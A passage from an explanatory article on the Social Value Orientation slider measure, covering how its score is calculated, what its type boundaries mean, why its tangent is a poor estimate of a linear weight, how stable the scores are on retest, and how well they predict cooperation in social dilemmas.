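| 6 | 100/50 | 85/85 | 15 | 35 |

Only these primary items count towards the slider score. Nine optional secondary items help distinguish joint-gain maximisers from inequality-averse people.

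To calculate the score, researchers average the six payoffs the person kept and the six payoffs they gave to the other. They then subtract 50 from each average and take the arctangent of the other's figure divided by the person's own:

slider score = arctan[(mean payoff to other − 50) / (mean payoff to self − 50)]

Suppose someone chooses 85/85 on items 1 and 3, 100/50 on item 2, and the middle option on the last three items (68/58, 75/75 and 93/68). Their own payoffs add up to 506, an average of 84.33, and the other person's add up to 421, an average of 70.17. Subtracting 50 from each average leaves 34.33 and 20.17. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.587, so the slider score is 30.4°. The same answers would give 39.8° without the subtraction, which is needed to measure the angle from the centre of the circle.

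### Where the type boundaries come from

Murphy and colleagues worked out the scores of people who follow one motive perfectly on all six items.

| Motive | Rule followed on every item | Slider score |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Largest lead over the other | −16.26° |
| Individualistic | Largest own payoff | −7.82° to 7.82° |
| Prosocial | Largest total | 37.09° to 52.91° |
| Prosocial | Smallest gap | 37.48° |
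| Altruistic | Largest payoff to the other | 61.39° |

Two of the rules give a range because each allows any choice on one item. Someone who cares only about their own payoff gets 85 whatever they choose on item 1, so they can give the other person anything from 15 to 85. Someone who wants the largest total payoff finds every point on item 5 equally good, since the two payoffs always add up to 150.

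Each boundary between types is halfway between two neighbouring ideal scores. The competitive score of −16.26° and the lowest individualistic score of −7.82° give a boundary at −12.04°. The highest individualistic score and the lowest prosocial one give 22.45°, and the highest prosocial score and the altruistic one give 57.15°. The person with a score of 30.4° is therefore prosocial. Murphy and colleagues advise against reducing scores to types, but they provide the boundaries for researchers who want to compare results with older studies.

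The ideal scores are much closer together than the directions −45°, 0°, 45° and 90° because the items limit the available choices. A pure altruist would accept nothing for themselves, but they have to take 85 on item 1, and the option that is best for the other person on item 2 gives the altruist 100. These payoffs raise the altruist's own average to 70, well to the right of the circle's centre. Similarly, a pure competitor wants to finish ahead of the other person but can do no better than a tie on item 3 (85/85).

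Scores can only range from −16.26° to 61.39°. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that this range is "squished" but say this does not harm the measure's validity. That is reasonable if researchers only want to rank people, but a compressed angle can't be read as the direction of someone's preferences.

### The transitivity check

Each item also compares two ideal points. If an answer nearer one end counts as a preference for that end, the six answers compare every pair. The answers pass the transitivity check if these preferences fit a single ranking. Someone who prefers 85/85 to 100/50, 100/50 to 50/100, and 50/100 to 85/85 fails because those preferences form a cycle.

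Few people fail the check. In the first part of Ackermann and colleagues' laboratory experiment, 2.7% of participants failed, close to the 2% in Murphy and colleagues' sample. Researchers can use the check to catch careless answers, as Ackermann and colleagues did by excluding people who failed it from their analyses.

### Seven scores for a linear chooser

The payoffs of the six items determine which slider scores a linear chooser can have. The results below are calculated from the published items, and Murphy and colleagues do not report them.

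A linear chooser picks one end of each line, because every step along the line changes the chooser's utility by the same amount. If the two ends are equally good, so is every point between them, and the chooser could pick any of them.

Which end it picks depends on whether w is above the cost divided by the gain, as in the choice between 100/50 and 85/85 discussed earlier, which is item 6 here. The cut-offs for all six items, in ascending order, are:

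- −3/7 (−0.43) on item 2
- 0 on item 1
- 7/17 (0.41) on item 4
- 3/7 (0.43) on item 6
- 1 on item 5
- 7/3 (2.33) on item 3

A weight of 0.4 is above the cut-offs for items 1 and 2 and below the rest, so an agent with this weight chooses 85/85, 100/50, 85/85, 85/15, 100/50 and 100/50. Its average payoffs are 92.5 for itself and 55.83 for the other, which gives a slider score of 7.82°. Any weight between 0 and 0.41 produces the same six answers and so the same score.

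Six cut-offs divide the possible weights into seven ranges, so a linear chooser has only seven possible scores, apart from ties.

| Slider score | Altruism weight (w) | Preference angle | Type | Tangent of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −16.26° | below −0.43 | below −23.2° | Competitive | −0.29 |
| −7.82° | −0.43 to 0 | −23.2° to 0° | Individualistic | −0.14 |
| 7.82° | 0 to 0.41 | 0° to 22.4° | Individualistic | 0.14 |
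| 28.6° | 0.41 to 0.43 | 22.4° to 23.2° | Prosocial | 0.55 |
| 37.09° | 0.43 to 1 | 23.2° to 45° | Prosocial | 0.76 |
| 52.91° | 1 to 2.33 | 45° to 66.8° | Prosocial | 1.32 |
| 61.39° | above 2.33 | above 66.8° | Altruistic | 1.83 |

The table covers agents that put a positive weight on their own payoff. A pure altruist, at 90°, also scores 61.39°. The slider handles more unusual preferences badly, because an agent that mainly wants to minimise its own payoff, and only slightly favours the other person, scores 60.4° and counts as altruistic.

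The calculation assumes that the options are exactly on the lines. The printed options, which Liu and colleagues list in full, are rounded to whole numbers, so a few are slightly better than the exact points would be. On item 5, for example, 88/63 and 63/88 add up to 151, while the ends add up to 150. A linear chooser with a weight close to one would take one of these two options instead of an end. Rounding has similar effects near the other cut-offs, except the one at zero. Overall, rounding raises the number of possible scores to 17 and removes 28.6° from the list.

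The extra scores come from narrow ranges of the weight w: −0.50 to −0.41, 0.36 to 0.50, 0.92 to 1.08, and 2.00 to 2.57. An agent with a weight of 0.4 scores 14.7° on the printed form instead of 7.82°, but is still individualistic. The boundaries between types also change little, from weights of −0.43, 0.41 and 2.33 to −0.41, 0.41 and 2.57. Crosetto and colleagues' software can show payoffs to two decimal places, which almost eliminates the problem.

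### What the score implies about w

Someone who values another person's point at 0.4 of their own would give up 10 points for a stranger to gain 26. The slider still classifies them as individualistic, and on exact lines they get the same score as someone with a weight of 0.01. The most common score in Murphy and colleagues' sample was 7.82°, which they describe as corresponding to perfectly individualistic choices. A linear chooser with any weight up to 0.41 makes the same choices, so the score doesn't show that someone is indifferent to the other person's payoff.

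A small increase in weight can change the score a lot. Raising the weight from 0.40 to 0.44 moves a linear chooser's score from 7.82° to 37.09°, more than a third of the slider's range, but raising it further to 0.99 leaves the score at 37.09°.

This is a problem for a common use of the score. Crosetto and colleagues' manual takes the tangent of the slider score as the weight on the other's payoff in a linear utility function, and their software calculates it automatically. In their example, a score of 22.8° gives a weight of 0.42. The tangent of the preference angle is w, but the slider score is a different angle. For three of the seven scores, the tangent falls outside the range of weights that produces the score. An agent with a score of 28.6° has a weight between 0.41 and 0.43, but the tangent is 0.55. A score of 61.39° means a weight above 2.33, where the tangent is 1.83, and a score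 of −16.26° means a weight below −0.43, where the tangent is −0.29.

Ackermann and colleagues also describe the score as a trigonometric function of the weight, and use its tangent to estimate how many units people would give up to bring someone else one unit. The average was 0.42 when participants knew nothing about the other person. It fell by 40%, to 0.25, when they learned that the other person had made a competitive choice, and rose by 38%, to 0.58, when they learned of a prosocial one. The scores clearly moved in these directions, but the percentages are much less certain because they assume that the tangent of the score equals the weight.

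Suppose half of a group scores 7.82° and the other half 37.09°. The average of their tangents is 0.45, but if they are all linear choosers, their average weight could be anything from 0.21 to 0.71. Changes in weight are just as hard to infer from the score. A linear chooser whose weight halves from 0.90 to 0.45 keeps the same score. If the weight instead falls by 9%, from 0.44 to 0.40, the chooser's willingness to pay appears to fall by 82%.

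### Two kinds of angle

Confusing the two angles can also lead a researcher to misclassify an agent. A linear chooser with a preference angle of −15° has a weight of −0.27 and a slider score of −7.82°, so it is individualistic. A researcher who mistook −15° for a slider score would classify it as competitive. A linear chooser with a preference angle of 60° has a weight of 1.73 and a slider score of 52.91°, so it is prosocial, but a slider score of 60° would be altruistic. The slider's boundaries therefore don't apply to ring angles or to the target angles researchers choose for artificial agents.

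In terms of preference angles, the slider's boundaries are at −23.2°, 22.4° and 66.8°, all within a degree of the ring's, so a person with linear preferences would nearly always get the same type from both. But in Murphy and colleagues' study, the two instruments agreed on only 75% of classifications. The boundaries differ too little to explain much of this disagreement, so most of it must come from errors, changes of mind or nonlinear preferences.

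For linear choosers, the slider adds little to a single choice among its four ideal points. Both methods assign them the same types, except at weights between 0.41 and 0.43. The slider's scores further divide them at weights of zero and one, but the ring measure still separates them more finely. The slider's high resolution comes from compromises, which linear choosers don't make.

### Scores between the seven values

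People's slider scores take many more values than the seven in the table. Murphy and colleagues found clusters in the prosocial and individualistic regions, with considerable variation around them. A score between the seven values must come from rounding, ties, errors, or from preferences that a linear model doesn't describe.

Ties are the least plausible explanation. A linear chooser with a weight of exactly 7/17 (about 0.41) is indifferent among all the options in item 4 and can have any score from 7.82° to 28.6°. Ties at the other cut-offs fill the remaining gaps. But if ties were the explanation, everyone with a score of 10°, 15° or 25° would have the same weight of 0.41, and it is very unlikely that so many people have weights exactly at a cut-off.

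Errors are more likely, and their effects depend on the person. If a competitive linear chooser picks the wrong end on any one item except item 3, its type changes to individualistic. An agent with a weight between 0.43 and 1 remains prosocial after one such mistake, unless the mistake is on item 4. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* found that completely random answers don't spread people evenly across the types.

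Liu and colleagues found that, among 8,021 people in 31 countries and regions, the slider classified 2.7% as competitive, while the triple-dominance measure classified 13.7%. The fragility of competitive scores may help explain the difference. Liu and colleagues attribute part of it to the many slider items that have no distinctly competitive option. On items 5 and 6, for example, a competitor and an individualist both choose 100/50. The two measures also have different cut-offs, so a linear chooser with a weight of −0.35 picks the competitive option on nearly all the triple-dominance items but is classified as individualistic by the slider.

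A person with curved preferences can get an intermediate score without making any mistakes. Suppose someone values each payoff at its logarithm, so that an extra unit matters less when the recipient already has more, and multiplies the other person's value by a fixed number. When both people have the same amount, that number is the weight on an extra unit for the other person. The table compares this chooser with a linear one, using exact lines.

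| Weight at equal payoffs | Linear chooser's slider score | Slider score with logarithmic values | Tangent of the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.8° | 9.0° | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 7.8° | 20.3° | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 37.1° | 30.8° | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 37.1° | 38.7° | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 52.9° | 49.8° | 1.18 |
| 3.0 | 61.4° | 56.3° | 1.50 |

The slider works much better for the person with logarithmic values. Their score rises smoothly with the weight, and its tangent is within about 30% of the weight for weights from 0.3 to 1.5. This is a reasonable defence of the measure, since many people probably have curved preferences. But it is a problem for the tangent formula, which assumes linear utility and yet is most accurate here for someone whose utility is logarithmic.

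The defence also depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose someone puts no weight on the other's payoff in itself but values each outcome at their own payoff minus 0.4 times the gap between the two payoffs. They choose equal payoffs on items 1, 3, 4 and 6, and 100/50 on items 2 and 5. Their slider score is 28.6°, with a tangent of 0.54, even though they would give up none of their own payoff to help the other person unless doing so reduced the gap. A researcher can't tell from the score alone which curve someone has.

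### Rankings that no weight can explain

The rankings from the transitivity check help to show how many people depart from the linear model. There are 24 ways to rank four points without ties, but a linear chooser can have only seven of them, one for each row of the table of scores. Murphy and colleagues report how often each ranking occurred:

- 27% ranked the points prosocial, individualistic, altruistic, competitive, which fits a weight between 0.43 and 1.
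- 25% ranked them prosocial, altruistic, individualistic, competitive, which fits a weight between 1 and 2.33.
- 10% had one of three other rankings that fit some weight.
- 13% ranked them prosocial, individualistic, competitive, altruistic, which fits no weight at all.
- 25% were recorded as indifferent between prosocial and individualistic, with competitive third and altruistic last.

The 13% passed the transitivity check, but no single weight fits their ranking, because preferring 85/85 to 100/50 requires a weight above 0.43 and preferring 85/15 to 50/100 requires one below 0.41. These cut-offs are so close that a slight error by someone with a weight near 0.42 could produce the ranking. Inequality aversion could also produce it. Someone who puts no weight on the other's payoff but subtracts 0.4 for each unit of difference between the two payoffs values 85/85 at 85, 100/50 at 80, 85/15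 at 57 and 50/100 at 30, which gives the same ranking.

The 25% recorded as indifferent are harder to interpret. A linear chooser who is indifferent between 85/85 and 100/50 has a weight of 3/7 and should rank the altruistic point above the competitive one. However, the answers that produce the most common score, 7.82°, imply a strict ranking of individualistic, prosocial, competitive, altruistic, which Murphy and colleagues' table does not include. Many of these people were therefore probably ordinary individualists, whose weights could be anywhere from 0 to 0.41.

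A person's ranking of the ideal points can also conflict with the type their score gives them. Someone who has the ranking that fits no weight and chooses the preferred end of every line scores 16.26°, which counts as individualistic, although they prefer the equal split to every other ideal point. This may not be rare. Greiff, Ackermann and Murphy (2018), in *Playing a Game or Making a Decision?*, used a version with five options per item and found a median score of exactly 16.26° in two experimental conditions.

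### Is the score a ratio scale?

Murphy and colleagues say that the slider measures SVO at the ratio level, and UBC Sauder's *Social Value Orientation (SVO) Slider*, a short guide to the instrument, repeats the claim. On a ratio scale, such as weight in kilograms, zero means none of the quantity and twice the number means twice as much. If the slider score were a ratio scale for concern about others, zero would mean no concern and 40° would mean twice as much concern as 20°.

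Someone who always maximises their own payoff can score anywhere from −7.82° to 7.82°, depending on their answer to item 1. They score exactly 0° only if they give the other person 50 on that item, yet Ackermann and colleagues say that 0° indicates perfect selfishness. Greiff and colleagues, who include two of the slider's designers, acknowledge in a footnote that, for this reason, self-interest doesn't produce a score of exactly zero.

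The ratio of two scores also doesn't give the ratio of the weights. A score of 37.09° is almost five times a score of 7.82°, but two linear choosers with these scores could have weights of 0.44 and 0.40, or of 0.90 and 0.01. The problem would remain even if we knew each person's preference angle exactly, because an angle of 60° is twice one of 30° but corresponds to three times the weight.

The claim is easier to defend as a description of the payoffs a person handed out. Those payoffs are amounts of money, which have a true zero, and the score is calculated directly from them. But the calculation measures them from 50/50, a point the designers chose, and turns their ratio into an angle, and neither step preserves ratios between people's concern for others.

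For linear choosers, the score is an ordinal scale, because a higher weight never lowers it. Researchers can use it to tell who puts more weight on a stranger's payoff, but only when the weights fall in ranges that give different scores. The scale is also ordinal for people with logarithmic values, and it distinguishes much smaller differences in weight. When people's preferences have different shapes, the score can rank them in the wrong order. The inequality-averse person who puts no weight on the other's payoff scores 28.6°, above a linear chooser with a weight of 0.4.

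A researcher who needs a weight can estimate it from the six answers instead of the score. *Social Propensities* lists being able to fit a utility model to the choices as an advantage of the slider. The simplest method is to use the cut-offs directly. For example, a linear chooser who takes 85/85 on item 6 and 100/50 on item 5 has a weight between 0.43 and 1. Adding the secondary items would narrow many of the ranges, since their cut-offs include weights of 0.2, 0.33 and 0.6. Compromises on several items would suggest that no single weight fits and that the model needs a curve or a penalty for inequality.

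## How stable the scores are and what they predict in people

A slider score describes a lasting orientation only if the same person would get a similar score next week or next year. Researchers test this by giving people the same instrument twice and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation near 1 means people kept their places relative to one another. A lower correlation can mean that their orientations changed or that their answers contained errors, and researchers can't tell which from two measurements alone.

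### Retests after a week or two

Murphy and colleagues gave 56 students the three main measures over three weekly sessions. The students took the triple-dominance and ring measures in the first session, the slider and triple-dominance measures in the second, and the ring and slider measures in the third.

| Instrument | Sessions | People retested | Same type both times | Correlation between angles |
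|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 2 and 3 | 46 | 89% | 0.92 |
| Triple-dominance | 1 and 2 | 46 | 70% | (gives types only) |
| Ring | 1 and 3 | 44 | 68% | 0.60 |

The correlations are imprecise because so few people were tested. The 95% confidence interval is 0.85 to 0.95 for the slider and 0.37 to 0.76 for the ring. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

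The schedule may have favoured the slider, though. Dividing money with a stranger was new to students when they first took the ring and triple-dominance measures, but they had already made 33 such choices by the time they saw the slider. The ring tests were also two weeks apart instead of one.

The 70% for the triple-dominance measure is low mostly because nine of the ten students who had no type in the first session had one a week later. Of the 36 who started with a type, 31 (86%) kept it, which is close to the slider's 89%. This comparison still somewhat favors the triple-dominance measure, because its six-of-nine rule tends to exclude people near the boundaries, who are the most likely to switch.

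All these percentages look high partly because most people belong to one of two types. Randomly shuffling the students' slider types from the third session would still leave about 49% of them with the same type as in the second.

In *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, Bakker and Dijkstra compared the instruments over three months in a student sample. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) report in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* that 78% of people in that study kept their slider type, 71% their ring type and 67% their triple-dominance type. The slider was again the most stable, but its lead over the ring was 7 percentage points instead of 21.

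### Months and years

Several other studies have retested the slider alone. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues cite studies by Ackermann and Murphy, with about an hour between tests, by Höglinger and Wehrli, with workers on the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk, and by Reyna and colleagues, with Argentine students. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues also gave the slider to 495 members of a representative Dutch panel every month from January to June 2021. *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality* (Frei, Wehrli and colleagues, 2025) followed the Mechanical Turk workers over six waves, starting with 1,009 people in the United States in November 2015 and ending in December 2019.

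| Study | People | Time between tests | Correlation between slider scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and Murphy | 124 | about an hour | 0.72 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 46 | one week | 0.92 |
| Höglinger and Wehrli | 872 | one week | 0.79 |
| Reyna and colleagues, no money at stake | 155 | one week | 0.75 |
| Reyna and colleagues, real money | 62 | one week | 0.35 |
| De Matos Fernandes and colleagues | 495 at the start | one month | 0.75 to 0.84 |
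| Bakker and Dijkstra | 86 to 89 | three months | 0.60 or 0.70 |
| De Matos Fernandes and colleagues | 495 at the start | five months | 0.66 |
| Frei and colleagues | 451 | two years | 0.64 |
| Frei and colleagues | 397 | four years | 0.58 |

Later papers report different values for the three-month result. Frei and colleagues give a correlation of 0.70 among 89 people, while de Matos Fernandes and colleagues, two of whom ran the original study, give 0.60 among 86. Different rules for excluding inconsistent answers might explain the difference.

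The correlation of 0.92 is the highest in the table and comes from the smallest sample. A correlation between 0.7 and 0.8 is a safer expectation for a retest within a few weeks.

Most of the month-to-month movement in the Dutch scores looks like error rather than change in people's orientations. If orientations had been drifting steadily, the correlations should have fallen as the gap between months grew. But January's scores correlated at 0.75 with February's and 0.72 with May's, and March's correlated at 0.82 with April's and 0.81 with June's. Only the correlation between January and June, 0.66, is clearly lower. January's answers seem to have contained the most error. People may have become better at the task, or the least careful may have dropped out. The researchers discarded 80 responses as inconsistent in January and 37 in June.

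Among the 230 people who took part every month, the intraclass correlation was 0.78. This means that about 78% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between people, and the rest from changes in the same person's score. The average change from one month to the next was between 3.4° and 5.0°. These small changes were enough to move about 12% of people to a different type each month, and those near the boundary between individualistic and prosocial were the most likely to switch.

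In the American data, the correlation fell slowly, from 0.79 after a week to 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. Half of the four-year shortfall from a perfect correlation was already present after a week. If the one-week shortfall is all measurement error, people's underlying orientations correlated at about 0.73 over four years (0.58 divided by 0.79). This estimate is rough because the one-week figure is an ordinary correlation, while the four-year figure is a rank correlation, which compares people's positions in the group instead of their exact scores.

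Frei and colleagues estimate that the average score fell by only about 0.6° a year, which they suggest may reflect familiarity with the task or events outside the study. Older people's scores changed less than younger people's. More than half of the original participants had dropped out by the final wave, but the researchers found no sign that people with particular scores were more likely to leave.

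Frei and colleagues also retested other measures on the same people. Scores two years apart correlated at 0.45 for a dictator game, in which a person divides 100 points with someone who has no say, and at 0.33 for a single choice in a prisoner's dilemma. A ten-question personality inventory was more stable than the slider, with nearly all its correlations above 0.75. The researchers conclude that the slider captures a behavioural tendency, more stable than a single decision but less stable than a broad personality trait. Part of the slider's advantage over the games must come from averaging six answers, but probably not all of it, since the most stable slider item alone had a two-year correlation of 0.57.

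### Whether to count the other person, and how much

The six slider items differed widely in stability. Item 4, which runs from 85/15 (competitive) to 50/100 (altruistic), was the most stable, with a rank correlation of 0.55 even after four years. Item 3, which runs from 85/85 to 50/100, had correlations of 0.38 after two years and 0.24 after four. Item 2, which runs from 85/15 to 100/50, had correlations of 0.26 after two years and 0.31 after four.

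Frei and colleagues attribute the pattern to the choice each item presents. On item 4, a person decides whether to consider the other's payoff at all. The same is true of items 1, 5 and 6, which were also fairly stable. On item 3, both ends are generous, so the person decides only how generous to be, while on item 2 neither end is generous. They infer that whether people consider others is a stable tendency, while how they do so depends more on the situation.

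The cut-offs for a linear chooser suggest another explanation. Such a chooser picks the altruistic end of item 3 only if w is above 2.33, and the competitive end of item 2 only if w is below −0.43. Few people seem to have weights that extreme, so nearly everyone should give the same answer on each item. In the Dutch panel, the average payoff people kept on item 2 was between 99.3 and 99.7 out of 100. When almost everyone agrees, the few remaining differences are largely slips, which don't repeat from year to year, so the correlation can be low even if nobody's concern for others has changed.

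One of Frei and colleagues' results supports this reading. On item 3, the size of people's changes did not grow with the time between tests, though it should have if their generosity had been shifting. The other items have cut-offs at 0, 0.41, 0.43 and 1, which cover the range where most weights probably lie. Their stability is good evidence that people keep roughly the same position in that range. It is weaker evidence that "whether" is more stable than "how much", because item 5, with its cut-off at 1, is partly a question of "how much".

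### What careless answers look like

Someone who picks a random point on each of the six lines will, on average, keep 80 and give the other person 62.5, which corresponds to a slider score of 22.6°. That is almost exactly the boundary between individualistic and prosocial, 22.45°. Scores from such careless answers would have a standard deviation of about 13°, so roughly half would count as individualistic, roughly half as prosocial, and almost none as competitive or altruistic.

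These figures are calculated from the published items and agree with Bakker and Dijkstra's test, in which the slider put the vast majority of random responses in the cooperative and individualistic categories. A rare type is therefore unlikely to result from carelessness alone, but either of the common types could.

Careless answering can't be detected from an average score either. The mean across all of Frei and colleagues' waves was 23.86°, with a standard deviation of 13.96°, and people answering at random would produce nearly the same two numbers. Frei and colleagues take the mean to show that people have prosocial preferences on average, because it is above the boundary, but the average for random answers, 22.6°, is above it too. The tangent of 22.6° is 0.42, which is also the average willingness to pay for a stranger's gain that Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy found among their participants.

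Two other features show that these people were not answering at random. Their scores peak near 10° and 35°, whereas random answers would most often produce scores between those peaks. Their scores also correlate from one wave to the next, which random scores wouldn't. The two peaks make the mean a poor description of the sample, because it falls between a largely individualistic group and a largely prosocial one. The mean would also shift if the relative sizes of the groups changed, even if neither group became more or less generous.

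If 10% of participants in such a sample carelessly answered every item at random both times, the mean would hardly change, but a retest correlation that would otherwise be 0.80 would fall to about 0.72. Answering only some items at random also pulls individual scores towards the middle. A selfish person whose careful answers give 7.82° will average about 10° if they answer one item in five at random, and a generous person at 37.09° will average about 35°.

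Researchers have two ways to remove such answers. The transitivity check would catch about five in eight sets of random answers. Bakker and Dijkstra proposed adding a length test like the one used with the ring measure. A person's average payoffs to self and other define a point, which is usually closer to (50, 50) for random answers than for consistent ones. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues excluded anyone whose point was less than 35 units from (50, 50), which would remove about 70% of random answers. In their data, 9% of responses failed the transitivity check, 7% failed the length test, and the two tests together removed 14%.

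A stricter length test makes the slider look more reliable. Increasing the minimum from 35 to 40 raised the intraclass correlation from 0.78 to 0.90, but it also removed 36% of responses, many of which were probably not careless. The person in the earlier worked example, who scored 30.4°, has a length of 39.8 and would fail because they compromised by choosing the middle option on three items.

### Predicting cooperation

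Retests show that the scores measure something lasting. To study whether it also predicts behavior outside the instrument, researchers have mostly used social dilemmas, which are games like the prisoner's dilemma.

In a second study, Murphy and colleagues had 100 people take the slider measure and then play a prisoner's dilemma once with an anonymous partner. A lottery decided whose choices would count for money. People with higher scores cooperated more often, but the correlation was only 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.42).

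Larger collections of studies give a similar figure. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 82 studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between social value orientation and cooperation. If half of a group were prosocial and half of the group cooperated, this correlation would mean that 65% of the prosocials cooperated, compared with 35% of the others. The correlation was higher in games where people decide how much to give to a common pool (0.29) than in games where they decide how much to take from one (0.22). Whether people played once or repeatedly made less difference than the researchers had expected.

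Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, obtained 0.32 from 39 studies with 5,521 people. This isn't independent confirmation, because they drew partly on the studies in the earlier meta-analysis. Their main contribution was to add what people expected others to do:

- SVO and cooperation: 0.32
- SVO and expected cooperation: 0.21
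- Expected cooperation and cooperation: 0.63

What people expected was thus a much better guide to their behaviour than their orientation. By itself, SVO accounts for about 10% of the variation in cooperation, and expectations account for about 39%. Using both raises the total to about 43%, so SVO adds only 4 percentage points once expectations are known. (These percentages follow from the three correlations.)

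Expectations seem to explain part of the link between SVO and cooperation. Prosocials expected more cooperation than individualists or competitors did, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, while individualists and competitors hardly differed. Pletzer and colleagues estimate that 0.12 of the total effect of 0.32 is explained by expectations.

That division depends on expectations causing cooperation. People who have already decided to cooperate might instead assume that others will do the same, or use that belief to justify their choice. Pletzer and colleagues reply that an earlier meta-analysis of 104 studies found the same correlation whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice. This counts against justification after the fact, but people can decide before anyone asks what they expect. The model's fit can't show the direction of causation, because a model with three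 paths fits three correlations perfectly whichever way the arrows point.

Prosocial behaviour includes generosity and reciprocity as well as cooperation (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020). The evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Pletzer and colleagues cite studies in which prosocials gave more to charity, volunteered more and did more for the environment. But Höglinger and Wehrli found only weak correlations between slider scores and the helpful acts that the Mechanical Turk workers reported.

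### Why a correct weight would still predict modestly

Even an exact weight might not determine someone's choice, because a linear chooser's move can depend on what it expects the other player to do. In the prisoner's dilemma that Frei and colleagues used, mutual cooperation gave 60 points each and mutual defection gave 20 each, while a lone defector got 100 and the cooperator got nothing. If p is the probability that the other player will cooperate, the cut-off for cooperating is

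w = (1 + p) / (4 − p).

The cut-off weight is 0.25 when the other player is certain to defect and rises to 0.67 when they are certain to cooperate. For weights between these values, the choice depends on how likely the other player is to cooperate.

The slider score adds uncertainty because different weights can produce the same score. On exact lines, linear choosers with weights of 0.45 and 0.90 both score 37.09°, but at p = 80%, where the cut-off is 0.56, only the one with a weight of 0.90 cooperates. The game shows only which side of the cut-off a person is on, so people with weights of 0.7 and 2 make the same choice even if their slider scores differ.

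People also respond to their expectations in a way that the linear model doesn't predict. A linear chooser becomes less willing to cooperate in this game as it grows more confident that the other player will, and its expectations make no difference in a decomposable dilemma. But in the pooled studies, people who expected others to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves.

People with low scores also tended to cooperate more when they expected others to cooperate. Pletzer and colleagues tested the idea that prosocials cooperate when they expect cooperation, while proselfs (individualists and competitors together) exploit it. The correlation between expectations and cooperation was 0.68 for prosocials and 0.58 for proselfs, a difference that was not statistically significant. Five of the ten studies in this comparison used one-shot games, in which a player who exploits a cooperator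 loses nothing later. The correlations among proselfs in those five studies ranged from 0.55 to 0.78.

A selfish linear chooser would defect in all of these games, whatever it expected. Reciprocity could explain why proselfs didn't, since many people may be willing to cooperate as long as they don't think the other person will take advantage of them. They may also have been projecting their own choices onto others, and the correlations can't show how much each explanation contributes. If reciprocity explains much of this pattern, a weight measured with a passive, anonymous stranger leaves out much of why people cooperate.

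Measurement error also limits prediction. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, the correlation between the measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Using the two-year retest correlations as reliabilities, 0.64 for the slider and 0.33 for the prisoner's dilemma, gives a maximum of about 0.46. Two measures taken on the same day might exceed this, because a passing mood can affect both. Still, the slider's correlations of 0.24 to 0.32 are more than half of this maximum, which makes them more impressive than they first appear. A single choice in a game is too changeable for any stable characteristic to predict it well.

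### Real and hypothetical stakes

SVO correlates less strongly with cooperation when participants are paid. Balliet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 without payment and 0.23 with it. Murphy and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.24, in a prisoner's dilemma played for real money.

One explanation is that people who want to look generous can do so at no cost when the payoffs are imaginary. Their answers on the instrument and in the game will then agree, even if they would be generous in neither with money at stake. On this view, 0.23 is the better estimate of how well SVO predicts costly cooperation. Another possibility is that payment gives everyone the same additional reason to defect, so differences in orientation would have less effect on their choices. The pooled correlations don't show which explanation is right, because they come from different studies, which may also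 have differed in their participants, games and instruments.

Pletzer and colleagues found almost exactly the same relationship between SVO and expected cooperation in paid and unpaid studies, so payment doesn't seem to affect how orientation shapes expectations. If this also holds for the studies in the earlier meta-analysis, payment must change how people act on their values and expectations rather than what they expect.

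The retests give conflicting evidence about whether payment makes the scores less stable. In Reyna and colleagues' Argentine study, the retest correlation was 0.75 without money and 0.35 with it, a difference that chance would not easily explain even though the paid group had only 62 people. But Höglinger and Wehrli also paid their much larger sample and found a one-week correlation of 0.79. Murphy and colleagues paid as well and found a correlation of 0.92. Something else about the Argentine study probably contributed to the low correlation in its paid group.

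Paid studies also differ widely in how much money is at stake. Choosing 85/85 over 100/50 could cost Murphy and colleagues' students 7.50 Swiss francs, though only four people per session received any money. The same choice cost the Mechanical Turk workers 7.5 US cents, and only if it was drawn for payment. Randomly assigning people to sliders with imaginary, small or large payoffs, then observing their choices in a dilemma with money at stake, would show which version predicts those choices better. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues list the comparison of paid and unpaid measurement among the open questions.

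## What the types conceal

Researchers often sort people into two groups, prosocials and proselfs, and count both individualists and competitors as proselfs. Larger groups make comparisons easier, but each label covers people who would sometimes make opposite choices.

### Equality or joint gain

Suppose someone will receive 70 either way and can decide whether a stranger gets 100 or 70. A joint-gain maximiser gives the stranger 100, because that makes the total 170 instead of 140. Someone who cares only about equality gives the stranger 70, which is 30 less for the stranger and no more for the chooser. A competitor would do the same to avoid being behind.

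An egalitarian who chooses 70/70 over 100/70 can also give up 30 of their own payoff without helping anyone. A linear chooser takes 100/70 whatever w is, because the stranger gets 70 either way.

The main instruments barely separate these motives. A person who always picks the smallest gap between the two payoffs scores 37.48° on the slider measure, and a linear chooser with a weight between 0.43 and 1 scores 37.09°. On the triple-dominance measure, both make nine prosocial choices.

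Researchers disagree about whether prosocials care more about the joint payoff or about equality. *How do individuals evaluate and respond to proequality decision makers* describes their motives as varied and cites Van Lange's 1999 proposal that they pursue both. *A New Look at the Theory of Social Value Orientations* (2008) emphasizes equality more. When researchers gave the triple-dominance items a fourth option with the largest joint payoff but an unequal split, prosocials still preferred the equal split.

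The nine secondary slider items help distinguish egalitarians from joint-gain maximisers. Each item is a line of possible payoff pairs that includes a point where the two payoffs are equal, which an egalitarian chooses. On six of the lines, the total is largest at one end, so a joint-gain maximiser chooses that end. On the other three, the total is constant, so a joint-gain maximiser is indifferent.

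The last column of the table applies to someone who values the total payoff minus a penalty for each unit of difference between the payoffs. It gives the penalty above which this person prefers the equal point.

| Ends of the line (self/other) | Equal point | Largest total | Penalty above which equality wins |
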